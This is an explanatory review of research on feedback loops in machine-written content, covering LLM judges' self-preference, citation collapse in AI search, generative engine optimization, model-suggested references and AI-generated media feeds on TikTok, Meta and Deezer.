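Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then judge the summaries. Each model tended to favor its own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. The researchers did not collect human ratings of these pairs, so the human summaries may have been worse. But quality can't explain all of the results. When two models judged the same pairs, each containing one summary from each model, their average scores for their own work added up to more than 100%, and they can't both have written the better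 summaries.

Researchers suspected that the models favored text they recognized as their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When further training made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 better at this, their self-preference also rose. But *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) covered more models and tasks and found no general self-preference.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. To control for quality, the researchers compared the ranks that different models gave the same answer. If the other seven models place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the self-preference is one place. Self-preference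 averaged 1.22 places out of a possible seven, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This comparison shows that judges rate their own answers higher than other judges do, but it doesn't show whose ratings are right. A model's ratings might reflect something useful that the others miss, and the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete. The test also included no human-written answers.

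Self-preference does not seem to require seeing the author's name. On 200 of the questions, it was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Style is a more likely cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so the wording was not the models' own. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made each selection. With labels added, judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, even when the label was false.

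In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, language models that were told who wrote their sources could favor those labeled as human-written. A preference for machine-written text measured without labels may therefore not hold in a system that displays authorship.

### Models choosing between human and machine descriptions

Whether judges favor machine text in general matters more for content loops. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, to choose between items based on pairs of short texts, one written by a person and the other by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the models saw each pair in both orders.

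As a check on quality, 13 research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written text.

| Item | Writer of the machine text | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
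| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count only the gap between model and human raters' preferences as bias. That gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The comparisons were also better controlled for products and papers than for films. The models wrote product texts from features extracted from the human description, and the paper abstracts had roughly matched lengths. But the models wrote film summaries from just the title and year, so those summaries could differ in content as well as style.

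Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data to test whether each model favored its own writing. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from that text's general appeal and the model's general taste, and the difference could be due to chance. All five models shared a preference for machine text, especially GPT-4's. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest, but the data are public.

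This doesn't contradict the results of Ansari and colleagues, who tested newer models and compared machine texts only with one another. A judge can favor machine text in general and text from its own model slightly more. In a feedback loop, the general preference gives every text generator an advantage over human writers, while self-preference matters most when the same model writes and judges.

### Could the machine text simply be better?

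Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that language models write fluent, concise prose, so their texts may be better than those of amateur writers. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Yu et al* that professionals and academics typically wrote the human-written product descriptions and abstracts. They also point to the research assistants' choices. If GPT-4's product descriptions were better for human readers, people should have chosen them more than 36% of the time. This is a good answer for products, although only about six people judged each type of item.

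Yu's objection is stronger for scientific abstracts, because people also preferred GPT-4's versions. Part of the models' preference therefore probably reflects real quality. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), human-written abstracts edited by a language model got 45% of choices, while purely human and purely machine-written abstracts each got 27% to 28%, so a model's editing evidently helped but having it write the whole abstract did not. Żatuchin also cites research in which strong judges mostly favored their own answers to checkable questions because those answers were correct.

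Some preferences, such as those for formatting and length, are harder to defend. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five AI judges with human readers on the same 30 pairs of texts. Four of the judges chose text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the readers did, while the fifth roughly agreed with the readers. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, though extra length may sometimes add useful detail.

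Automated raters do not always prefer machine-written text. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave student essays and AI-written essays nearly the same average score, about 66, but AI markers scored the AI-written ones lower. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two AI judges favored feedback on stories from their own model family by 3 to 4 percentage points, while a third rated its own family's feedback about 3 points lower than other judges did.

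### How a modest preference compounds

All of these experiments cover a single round. The two-candidate selection described earlier shows what repetition could do. If an AI judge picks the machine version in 60% of mixed pairs and p is the machine share of the pool, then

new p = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2 × p(1 − p).

Starting from 10%, the machine-written share rises to 12% after one round, 22% after five, 43% after ten and 85% after twenty. This assumes that the preference stays constant and that the winners supply the next round's candidates.

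New human writing can stop this growth. If people replace 10% of the pool with fresh human text each round, the machine share settles at 44%. If they replace more than a sixth, machine text eventually disappears. That threshold holds only if nobody adds new machine text from outside, which is unrealistic when such text is cheap to produce.

Raters who prefer human text can also offset the models' preference, as long as machine text wins on average only half of the pairs that contain one human and one machine text. At the rates Laurito and colleagues found for GPT-4's product descriptions, people would have to judge about 74% of the pairs. For GPT-4's abstracts, even an all-human panel would not stop the growth of machine text, because people chose the machine version 61% of the time.

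The preference may change between rounds. It could weaken if human writers adopt the style that judges score highly, or if developers retrain a retriever on suitable human-written data. Retraining on machine text could strengthen it, as it did for Contriever.

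## Citation loops in AI search

An AI search engine, such as ChatGPT with web search, answers questions using web pages it fetches, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and cites some of those pages as sources. Suppose a blogger asks it for the best hiking boots, has a chatbot expand the answer into an article and publishes the result. Later, someone else asks the same question, and the search engine cites that article. Its new answer is partly based on its earlier one, although the citation looks like an outside source.

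This loop can run as fast as search engines index new pages, because it doesn't require retraining the model. Retrievers and AI judges often score machine-written text higher than human-written text, which gives machine-written articles an advantage from the start.

### Ten answers about Twitch streamers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated the loop. In one run, they gave GPT-5.2 six web pages and asked it ten times who the best current streamers were on Twitch, a live video site. All ten answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. The researchers then turned one of the answers into an online article, replaced one of the six pages with it, and asked ten more times.

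They kept repeating this, and by the fifth round all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. xQc was in every answer, while Ninja, a frequent choice at the start, was in none.

Chance had a large effect on which items survived. Nine separate runs of the same question ended with different lists. When the question was about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers in the first round and in none by the tenth round. Across the comparison questions, about 7% to 10% of the items that every first-round answer mentioned were gone by the end.

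### Three ways to feed answers back

Druck and Smith used 1,019 questions and three families of models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They started from pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for those questions in January 2026. Most of the questions asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. The rest were open-ended, such as how to improve one's personal branding.

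The simulations differed in how the model's own articles reached it:

- In "Replace All", ten new articles based on the latest answers replaced every source in each round.
- In "Replace One", a single new article replaced one of the original sources in each round.
- In "Search", each new article joined a pool with the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages from the pool.

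The researchers counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items, and an open question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% already met the definition in the first round, before the model saw any of its own articles.

| Simulation | Model | Comparison questions collapsed, start to end | Open questions collapsed, start to end |
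|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% to 88% | 30% to 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% to 88% | 21% to 95% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% to 77% | 32% to 75% |
| Search, larger test | GPT-5.2 | 7% to 74% | 8% to 83% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% to 80% | 7% to 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% to 92% | 11% to 98% |

The Search version is the most realistic because the new articles had to compete with the original pages, and it still produced collapse in about three quarters of cases. Questions whose first answers were longer and named more items were somewhat more resistant to collapse.

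As a control, Druck and Smith ran the process without adding any of the model's own articles. The answers then varied only as much as expected from random sampling, so repeated questioning alone did not cause the collapse.

### The effect of a single self-written page

One article written by the model was often enough to make a question collapse. In the second round of Replace One, the model's five to ten sources included one article it had written. By then 23% of the comparison questions had already collapsed, compared with 29% in Replace All, where the model had written every source.

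The model also cited its own article far more often than the other sources. In that round, the citation rate was 38.9% for self-written articles, 9.4% for original pages that a detector labeled as AI-written, and 7.4% for those it labeled as human-written. The rates for the two kinds of original pages were close, so AI authorship in general explains little of the gap.

Better quality explains some of the higher citation rate for self-written articles. GPT-5.2 graded every source and gave the self-written articles higher marks for relevance, organization and answering the question directly. Druck and Smith then compared only sources with full marks on all three. The citation rate was still 38.2% for the 75 self-written articles and 13.3% for the 118 original pages. In a statistical model that adjusted for eight quality grades, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate,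 and being an AI-written original page added nothing.

The grades may not reflect an important feature of self-written articles. Each one expands an answer to the same question the model will receive again, and that answer already draws on all the sources. The model may cite the article because its content agrees with the model's answer, or because the model favors its style. Druck and Smith could not separate these explanations, and they did not test whether one model favors articles based on another model's answers. On the web, Gemini may well retrieve an article based on a ChatGPT answer before ChatGPT does.

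The simulations also left out new human writing. On the web, people keep publishing reviews and news while machine-written articles accumulate, and the earlier calculations suggest that a steady supply of outside material can stop a takeover. Replace All and Replace One also assumed that the search engine would find the new articles. The 79.6% therefore measures what happens when a model repeatedly receives its own answers, and the rate on the open web could be much lower.

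### How many cited pages are machine-written

The same project estimated how much of the material ChatGPT cites is AI-written. For the questions in the study, the detector GPTZero classified 38.9% of ChatGPT's references as AI-written or a mixture of human and AI writing in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. The share rose from 41.1% to 45.8% for comparison questions and from 20.6% to 27.5% for open ones.

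A loop could produce this rise, but so could a general increase in AI-written pages. The detector cannot identify which articles started as ChatGPT's own answers, which is what mattered in the simulations. The detector's errors affect these percentages but not the collapse rates. Druck and Smith work at Graphite Growth, which has a commercial interest in search visibility, and some of the questions came from the company's tracking tool.

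An independent audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), found a much smaller share. It put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines through their public websites. Of the cited pages the researchers could read, a different detector, Pangram, classified about 16% as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

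The detectors probably don't account for most of the difference. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested both detectors on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and each missed about 30%. The choice of questions is a more likely reason. Government sites and Wikipedia were prominent among the sources in the audit, whereas questions about the best product lead to the kind of list that marketers mass-produce. In Druck and Smith's data, comparison questions had many more AI-written references than open ones, which fits this explanation.

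### Accurate answers from machine-written sources

A search engine can come to depend on machine-written pages without giving worse answers. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with 1,000 questions and the text of ten Google results for each. In each of 20 rounds, they added one machine-written page per question, until these pages made up 67% of the pool.

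The test used two kinds of added page. For the first, GPT-5-nano acted as a search-optimization specialist and combined several original pages into a new article full of useful keywords. For the second, it wrote an engaging article without using the original pages, then replaced names and facts with plausible but wrong ones. Two rankers, BM25 (an older word-matching method) and one built on GPT-5-nano, chose the top ten results. The table shows the results after 20 rounds.

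| Added pages | Ranker | Machine-written share of top ten | Machine-written share of citations | Answer accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimized | BM25 | 81.0% | 87.0% | 68.2% to 67.7% |
| Search-optimized | AI ranker | 80.0% | 81.7% | 68.4% to 70.2% |
| Deliberately false | BM25 | 19.0% | 0.5% | 68.2% to 65.6% |
| Deliberately false | AI ranker | 0.1% | 0.0% | 68.4% to 67.9% |

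Both rankers gave about 80% of the top ten places to the machine-written, search-optimized pages. Each question had 20 of these pages and 10 original ones, so each optimized page had about a 40% chance of a top-ten place, compared with about 20% for each original page.

Accuracy held up because more of the new pages were correct. An AI judge found that 67% of them agreed with the known correct answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. Yu and colleagues worry that such a system seems to work well while its sources become less varied. If the original pages share an error, articles compiled from them will probably repeat it, and ten agreeing search results will look like independent confirmation.

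The experiment covers only part of the loop. The added pages came from a fixed set of original pages, and no answer from one round became a source in the next.

### A forerunner with ten rounds of feedback

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, had already tested the repeated version with older models. The title comes from a theory in communication research that people keep quiet when they think their opinion is unpopular. Here, the silence refers to human writing, which search results stop showing in the simulation.

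The researchers took 200 factual questions from each of four datasets. In the first round, five language models answered every question from memory, and the researchers added the answers to the searchable collection. In later rounds, the models retrieved five documents before writing new answers, which the researchers also added to the collection.

After the first batch, machine-written texts held between 20% and 88% of the top five places, depending on the dataset and search method. After ten rounds, human writing made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in all four datasets. This was partly because the collection by then held about 50 machine-written texts for each question, enough to fill all 50 places.

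The models answered about as many questions correctly in the last round as in the first, but the search results got worse. On two of the datasets, a correct answer appeared in the top five results about a fifth less often by the last round.

These results are compatible because the questions split into two groups. When the models answered a question correctly, almost every top result came to contain the correct answer, but when they answered it wrongly, documents repeating the mistake pushed correct ones too far down the rankings to be retrieved. Far fewer questions switched between right and wrong after the second round. The average score stayed steady, so it did not show that errors had become harder to correct.

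The result held when Chen and colleagues introduced stronger models in later rounds. Answers improved, but the human-written share of the top five results for one dataset still fell from 78% to 6%.

### When false pages get through

Yu and colleagues' AI ranker excluded nearly all the deliberately false pages, but it may have done so because they were less relevant, not because they were false. Unlike the search-optimized pages, the false ones did not use content and keywords from pages Google already ranked highly. The judge also found the correct answer in 38% of the false pages.

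Chen and colleagues planted documents that argued for a specific wrong answer to each question. Three neural retrievers filled 49% to 74% of the top five places with these documents, compared with 18% to 47% for BM25. On two datasets, the answering systems then gave the planted wrong answer more often than the correct one. Later rounds corrected only a few of the errors.

The two experiments differ in their models, rankers and methods of writing false pages, so they do not establish which defense made the difference. They suggest, however, that a false page is much more dangerous when it closely addresses the question. The answering model added protection in Yu and colleagues' test, where false pages took 19% of the top ten places in BM25's rankings but received only 0.5% of the model's citations.

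### Pages written to win citations

Some publishers deliberately close the loop by trying to win mentions and citations in AI answers. This practice is called generative engine optimization, by analogy with search engine optimization.

*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) describes how a company called Ranqo uses the answers of AI search engines as a score to decide what to write next for its customers. Its software regularly asks five of these engines questions that a buyer might ask, records which brands they mention, and looks for questions where the customer's brand is missing. One AI agent then chooses topics, another drafts an article, and a third makes it sound more natural. The software then asks the questions again to measure the change.

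Kumar, who works for Ranqo, leaves open whether the articles cause more citations and proposes a randomized trial to find out. The existing data come mostly from brands that had not acted on Ranqo's advice, and those brands' visibility stayed flat or declined slightly.

Those data do show that brands started from unequal positions. On the first day of tracking, famous brands appeared in 73% of answers to relevant questions that did not name them, mid-sized brands in 44%, and small brands in 11%. A brand's own website received only 2.9% of the citations. Ranked lists of the "best" products in a category received about 21%, so a small company may gain more from a place on someone else's list than from another page on its own site. The comparison does not separate fame from quality, so the famous brands may have appeared more often because they are better or more relevant.

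### What is known to work

Advice about page design often rests on misleading comparisons. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) followed 158,099 answers about home internet service and business software for 90 days. In the home internet data, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one. But such blocks are more common on websites that AI search engines cite often for other reasons. When the researchers compared pages on the same website, the advantage disappeared. The same happened with summary boxes, author boxes and machine-readable labels.

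Closeness in meaning to the questions people asked was the one page feature that passed every check. An increase of one standard deviation in the closeness of either a page's title or its best-matching paragraph went with 14% to 16% more citations. This is a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. How often and how high that search ranked a page explained 32% of the differences in citations between pages on the same site, while all the measured page features together explained 2.8%.

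An article expanded from an AI answer has this advantage because it addresses a question directly and in similar words. So Druck and Smith's assumption that a search engine would find such an article is reasonable, at least when people ask nearly the same question.

Real AI search is also less stable than their simulation. Each time someone asks a question, ChatGPT rewrites it into about four new search queries. Chen and Koudas found that two runs of the same question on the same day shared only about 15% of their cited pages. Over ten weeks, the set of heavily cited pages mostly changed. A self-written article may therefore influence one answer and be absent from the next, which would slow the loop.

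Brand names persist in ChatGPT's answers more than the cited pages do. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that was not in the question, none of the pages it cited named that brand. The model evidently supplied many names from memory. It also included familiar brands in its search queries, which made pages about them easier to find. These tests used small models through a programming interface, so ChatGPT's public website may behave differently.

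Experiments that edit pages give mixed results. Kumar summarizes a 2024 benchmark from Princeton in which adding quotations, statistics or references increased a page's visibility in answers by roughly 25% to 40%. A later benchmark, C-SEO Bench, found that most such techniques did not help and several did harm. Chen and Koudas point out that these experiments give the model a fixed set of sources, so they leave out the earlier step in which pages compete to be retrieved.

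*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) notes that when one source increases its share of an answer, other sources lose some of theirs. A technique that helps the first hiking-boot company to try it may therefore stop helping once every competitor has copied it. The web would then have many more pages written for AI search engines, but citations would be divided much as before.

### References suggested by language models

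Scientists who ask a language model for references can create a slower loop of the same kind. If the model suggests papers that already have many citations and the scientists cite them, those papers gain even more citations.

Earlier research indicates that models favor famous work. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models wrote reference lists. The lists strongly favored highly cited papers and prestigious journals, and the review concludes that models amplify the biases of human citation practice. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes a similar preference in ChatGPT, except that ChatGPT favored older papers, while the models in Algaba and colleagues' experiments favored more recent ones.

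A small extra preference could change citation counts noticeably. Suppose paper A has 200 citations and paper B has 100. If the next 300 citations follow the existing counts, A gets 200 of them and keeps its two-thirds share. Now suppose half of those 300 citations come from authors who follow a model's suggestion, and the model picks A 80% of the time. A then gets 220 of the 300, and its overall share rises to 70%. If a later model or search tool learns from the new counts, the next round starts from a larger gap.

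This calculation assumes that authors accept the suggestions without checking them against their own reading. The experiments on reference lists measured only what models suggest. An effect on later citation counts also depends on which suggestions authors keep and what journals publish.

Models can concentrate citations even when they cannot see which papers are popular. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 120 real papers about one machine-learning technique. They hid the citation counts and journals, replaced the authors' names with invented ones and shuffled the publication years. Eleven models then wrote 120 short articles each. For each article, the model saw 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and could cite at most ten.

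Random choice would have given the twelve most-cited papers 15.6% of all citations. Each model's twelve most-cited papers received between 23% and 30%. The models' choices were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.65 between any two models. Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices were about as evenly spread as random ones. One expert did most of that work, but excluding that person's choices did not change this result.

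The models' preference depended mainly on what the abstracts said. It persisted when the researchers had every title and abstract reworded, and it favored papers about core methods over those about applications. The models may have learned from their training data which kinds of paper collect citations, or they may share a standard for what an important paper sounds like. If the second explanation is right, models could make previously unpopular papers popular, and ordinary cumulative advantage could then keep them ahead.

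Alemohammad and colleagues also ran eight of the models for twelve rounds, adding the machine-written articles to the pool of papers to cite. By the end, real papers made up 8% of the pool and received 15.6% of the citations. On average, the models cited a real paper 63% of the time when shown one, up from 33% at the start. This is the opposite of the preference for self-written sources in *RAG Collapse*, perhaps because the articles here were not answers to the question at hand. The experiment was not a full popularity loop, since being cited never made a paper more likely to appear in later rounds.

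Authors who consult several models would only partly reduce the concentration. When the researchers combined the eleven models' choices in equal proportions, they were left with 72% of the average model's excess overlap between reference lists. The best weighted combination left about 55%, mostly because it dropped the models with the strongest preferences.

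## Feeds of AI-made content for human audiences

AI-made videos, pictures and songs mostly compete for human attention, unlike the pages some publishers write for AI search engines. In the main feedback loop, a producer posts many AI-made variants, the platform's ranking system shows a few of them widely, and the producer makes more like those. Critics call the resulting low-quality material "AI slop".

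### Why cheap production strengthens selection

In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) compared the prices of video generators for AI Forensics, a foundation-funded research group. A five-second clip from the cheapest model cost $0.40, and an eight-second clip from Google's Veo 3 cost $3.20.

Suppose two accounts each have $200 to spend on a first round of videos. One films its videos at $100 each, and the other generates them at $2 each. Both draw on the same pool of formats, 2% of which average 10,000 views while the rest average 1,000. After the first round, each account makes only videos in its best format.

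| | Filmed | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Videos for $200 | 2 | 100 |
| Average views per video, first round | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| Chance of finding a strong format | 4% | 87% |
| Expected views per video, second round | about 1,360 | about 8,810 |

The AI-made videos do no better on average than the filmed ones in the first round, but they do better in the second because a strong format usually turns up among 100 attempts and rarely among two. Even if every AI-made video got only half the views of a filmed video in the same format, the AI-made videos would average about 4,400 views in the second round, more than three times the average for the filmed ones. Meta's email test, described earlier, benefited from many attempts in the same way.

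Some videos do well by luck, so views identify strong formats less reliably than the example assumes. If 2% of the ordinary videos also reach 10,000 views by chance, the AI account will see about two strong videos and two lucky ones, and copying one of the four at random will work only half the time. Low costs help here too, because the account can spend $20 on ten more videos in a promising format and see whether the result repeats. The gains would shrink if every account did this, because viewers have limited time.

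### Automated accounts on TikTok

Stanusch and colleagues use the term "agentic AI accounts" for accounts that automate production with generative AI and repeatedly test what the platform and its users respond to. They found some by opening a new TikTok account, watching AI-made videos to the end and skipping the others within five seconds. TikTok's "For You" feed then recommended more AI-made videos, which led the researchers to the accounts that posted them.

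They monitored 354 of these accounts from 13 August to 13 September 2025. Together the accounts had uploaded 43,798 posts, 9,898 of them during that month, and had collected more than 4.5 billion views. About two thirds of the accounts were created in 2025.

Posting more did not reliably bring more views. Among the 205 accounts that posted during the month, the number of uploads ranged from 1 to 374 and had a correlation of only 0.20 with views, accounting for about 4% of the variation in them. None of the ten most active accounts was among the ten most viewed. The most active account posted 374 clips styled as news reports, which averaged about 23,400 views and totaled 8.8 million. The most viewed account reached 98 million views with at most 104 uploads.

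This pattern is consistent with most videos failing and a few bringing most of the views. A higher volume of videos improves the odds of a hit but doesn't determine how large it will be. Volume correlated more closely with new followers (0.57), and followers matter because TikTok's payment program requires them.

The ten most active accounts also posted different content from the ten most viewed. Half of the most active accounts specialized in sexualized images of women or young-looking girls, but none of the most viewed did. The most viewed accounts mainly posted content featuring toddlers, animals, cartoons and sensational stories. If every account copied whatever had the most views, the two groups' content should be more similar. Some account owners may care more about followers or sales than about views, or may keep posting because they have not yet had a hit.

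Two thirds of the monitored accounts repeated one type of content with slight variations, while 19% tried many types. Owners who experiment until something works and then repeat it would produce this pattern, but so would owners who choose one topic at the start and never change it. Stanusch and colleagues did not observe how the owners made their decisions, so the evidence for the full loop is indirect.

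The sample also overstates how well such accounts usually do. The researchers found them through TikTok's recommendations, so accounts whose videos TikTok rarely recommended were unlikely to be included. The researchers acknowledge that this method also led them to many accounts with sexualized content.

### How formats spread between accounts

An account can also learn from other accounts' results. When a format went viral on TikTok, Stanusch and colleagues saw new accounts spring up to exploit it. They counted 22 accounts that specialized in AI-generated scenes of young women in crowded metro carriages. Selection can therefore continue after an account stops posting, if others have already copied its successful videos.

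Commercial tools make this copying easier. One of the monitored accounts linked to Yapper.so, a website that offers ready-made prompts and a catalog of example videos, some with their view counts. Beginners can use those counts to choose a format that has already worked for someone else, without making the failed attempts themselves.

Topics also come from news events outside the loop, even if the images and treatment come from within it. Wilkins (2026), in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, reported in October that content mills were making thousands of patriotic Facebook reels about the US war against Iran.

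### The money behind the accounts

Payments from platforms give producers another number to try to increase. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), an academic paper on how people understand AI slop, argues that the major platforms fund slop through their creator payment programs while developing their own AI tools.

On TikTok, though, only 13% of the monitored accounts' videos were eligible for direct payment. The Creator Rewards Program requires an account to have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Each video must also last at least a minute and get at least 1,000 views. Of the 354 accounts, 129 had enough followers, 89 of those also had enough views, and 62 of those had made at least one video longer than a minute.

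Most of the videos lasted five to eight seconds, the usual length of a video generator's output. Some producers got past this limit by joining several versions of the same scene. In one video, a cat rescues children from a hole filled with cement, and the 35-second story then plays again with slightly different images. The payment rule had led the producer to make the video longer without adding new content.

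Stanusch and colleagues estimated that 10,289 of the videos had cost between $8,100 and $25,800 to generate, or about $0.80 to $2.50 each. At those prices, an account can continue for a long time without much income. To make money in other ways, 12 accounts posted advertisements or sponsored content, and 38 used their profiles to promote AI tools or courses on making viral videos. Two accounts switched to selling health supplements, and their views fell steeply. Their earlier audience evidently did not follow them to the new content, though TikTok may also have limited its reach.

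### How much of a feed is AI-made

Measurements of AI-made content depend heavily on where researchers look. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an earlier investigation for AI Forensics, examined search results instead of feeds because feeds adapt to each user. In June 2025, the researchers collected the top 30 results in Spain, Germany and Poland for TikTok and Instagram hashtags about politics, history, health and the pope. Two people independently judged each video or image without seeing its hashtags or AI labels, then settled disagreements by discussion.

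About a quarter of TikTok's results contained AI-made images or video. The share was 18% to 40% for history, depending on country and date, and 3% to 17% for health. Instagram's results contained only 13 different AI-made posts. Automated accounts had posted 121 of the 140 different AI-made videos on TikTok. The study counted an account as automated if its ten latest posts consisted entirely of AI imagery. This criterion doesn't measure how much of the work software did.

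TikTok users shared the AI-made videos about 15% more often than the others. The researchers found no strong relationship between AI imagery and a video's position in the search results. The high proportion of AI-made videos in those results is therefore not evidence that TikTok's search ranker favored them, since a large supply could have produced the same proportion.

For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, based on data from May 2026, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classified 294 of the first 500 videos in its "For You" feed, or 59%, as AI slop. In an earlier run of the same test on a new YouTube account, it classified 104 of 500, or 21%, as AI slop. Kapwing also counted AI slop among 10,742 videos on the pages for popular TikTok hashtags. The 59% comes only from the 500 videos on the new account, as Southern (2026) points out in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*,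 but news reports sometimes combine the two TikTok samples.

One account is a small basis for a claim about all new users. TikTok chooses videos based partly on location, language and what the user has already watched, so another new account could see a very different mix. The margin of error would be about four percentage points either way only if the 500 videos were independent draws. Kapwing also does not report how long its tester watched each video, which could matter a great deal because AI Forensics filled its own feed with AI-made videos by watching them to the end.

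Kapwing describes slop as "careless, low-quality content generated using automatic computer applications" and distributed to gain views or sway opinion, but the count included any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with AI-written scripts and AI voices. A carefully made AI animation could therefore count as slop. Kapwing, which Constantin (2026) identifies as a video-editing platform in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, has a commercial interest in the subject.

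The hashtag pages varied even more than the search results had.

| TikTok category | Share Kapwing classed as AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

Kapwing's figure for history is within the range that AI Forensics found a year earlier, but its figure for health is about twice the highest that AI Forensics found. The higher health figure could reflect growth, but the two teams used different hashtags, definitions and places.

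A viewer's reactions can further increase the share of AI-made content. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* points out that a ranker treats likes and shares of AI-made posts as signs of interest in such posts. Complaints can have the same effect. Stanusch and colleagues note that users who comment to call a video slop also add to its engagement, much like the users on X who reply to posts they dislike.

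### When the platform owns the generator and the ranker

A platform that runs its own generator can connect the parts of the loop more directly. Meta did this with Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos that it introduced in the Meta AI app in September 2025. According to Engadget's *Meta now has a feed for AI slop*, users can scroll through other people's clips, adapt them or make new ones, and post the results to Instagram or Facebook.

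The option to adapt a clip combines both earlier mechanisms in one product. A clip that many people see has more chances to be adapted, and the versions that spread can be adapted in turn. Meta also suggests prompts, so making a new version can take only a few taps. *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) describes a breakdancing mouse with 1,000 likes and 12 mostly nonsensical comments, followed by a tidal wave, a waving cat and Jesus handing out fish.

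Public reports do not establish whether Meta uses likes, watch time or adaptations on Vibes to train the video generator. Meta knows how to do this, since it has trained an advertising model on clicks. The feedback loop on Vibes can run without such training because users choose which videos to copy, but training would extend the loop's effects to every user's videos.

Meta went further in a test that became public in June 2026, when its software both chose the topics and produced the content. According to a report by the technology news site The Verge, reproduced in TechYes' *Meta app ai clickbait articles*, a "For You" area in the Meta AI app showed personalized cards that looked like news headlines. WinBuzzer's *Meta Test For AI Generated Story Cards Raises Labeling Questions Open* (2026) describes a British version with cards about tea, queuing, pubs, football, the royal family and manners.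 The examples had no obvious AI label or clear sources. PCWPlus' *A Meta saját AI-kattintásvadász hírekkel kísérletezett*, a Hungarian summary of The Verge's findings, reports that one picture showed two copies of Queen Elizabeth II, who had died years earlier.

PCWPlus also reports that Meta AI wrote each article only after the user tapped its card, so the tap could not measure the article's quality. If Meta used taps to choose later cards, it would favor attractive headlines and pictures. Time spent reading could have been used to score the text, but it is unclear from the reports whether Meta recorded it.

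They also do not show that clicks trained the generator. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, first said that the company was testing a daily feed "tailored to your interests". Meta could tailor a feed through prompts or ranking alone, without training the generator on clicks. After further questions from The Verge, Clayton said that the test covered a limited number of users and that Meta would withdraw the feature. The Verge's reporter replied that at least three colleagues also had access.

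### Many uploads and few listeners

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the music service received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. The daily number was 30,000 in September 2025 and 60,000 in January 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI created uploads* (2026).

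| Quantity | AI-generated music on Deezer |
|---|---|
| Supply | Over half of new uploads on peak days |
| Exposure | Excluded from automatic recommendations and editorial playlists |
| Recorded engagement | 1% to 3% of all streams |
| Faked engagement | Up to 85% of those streams in 2025 |
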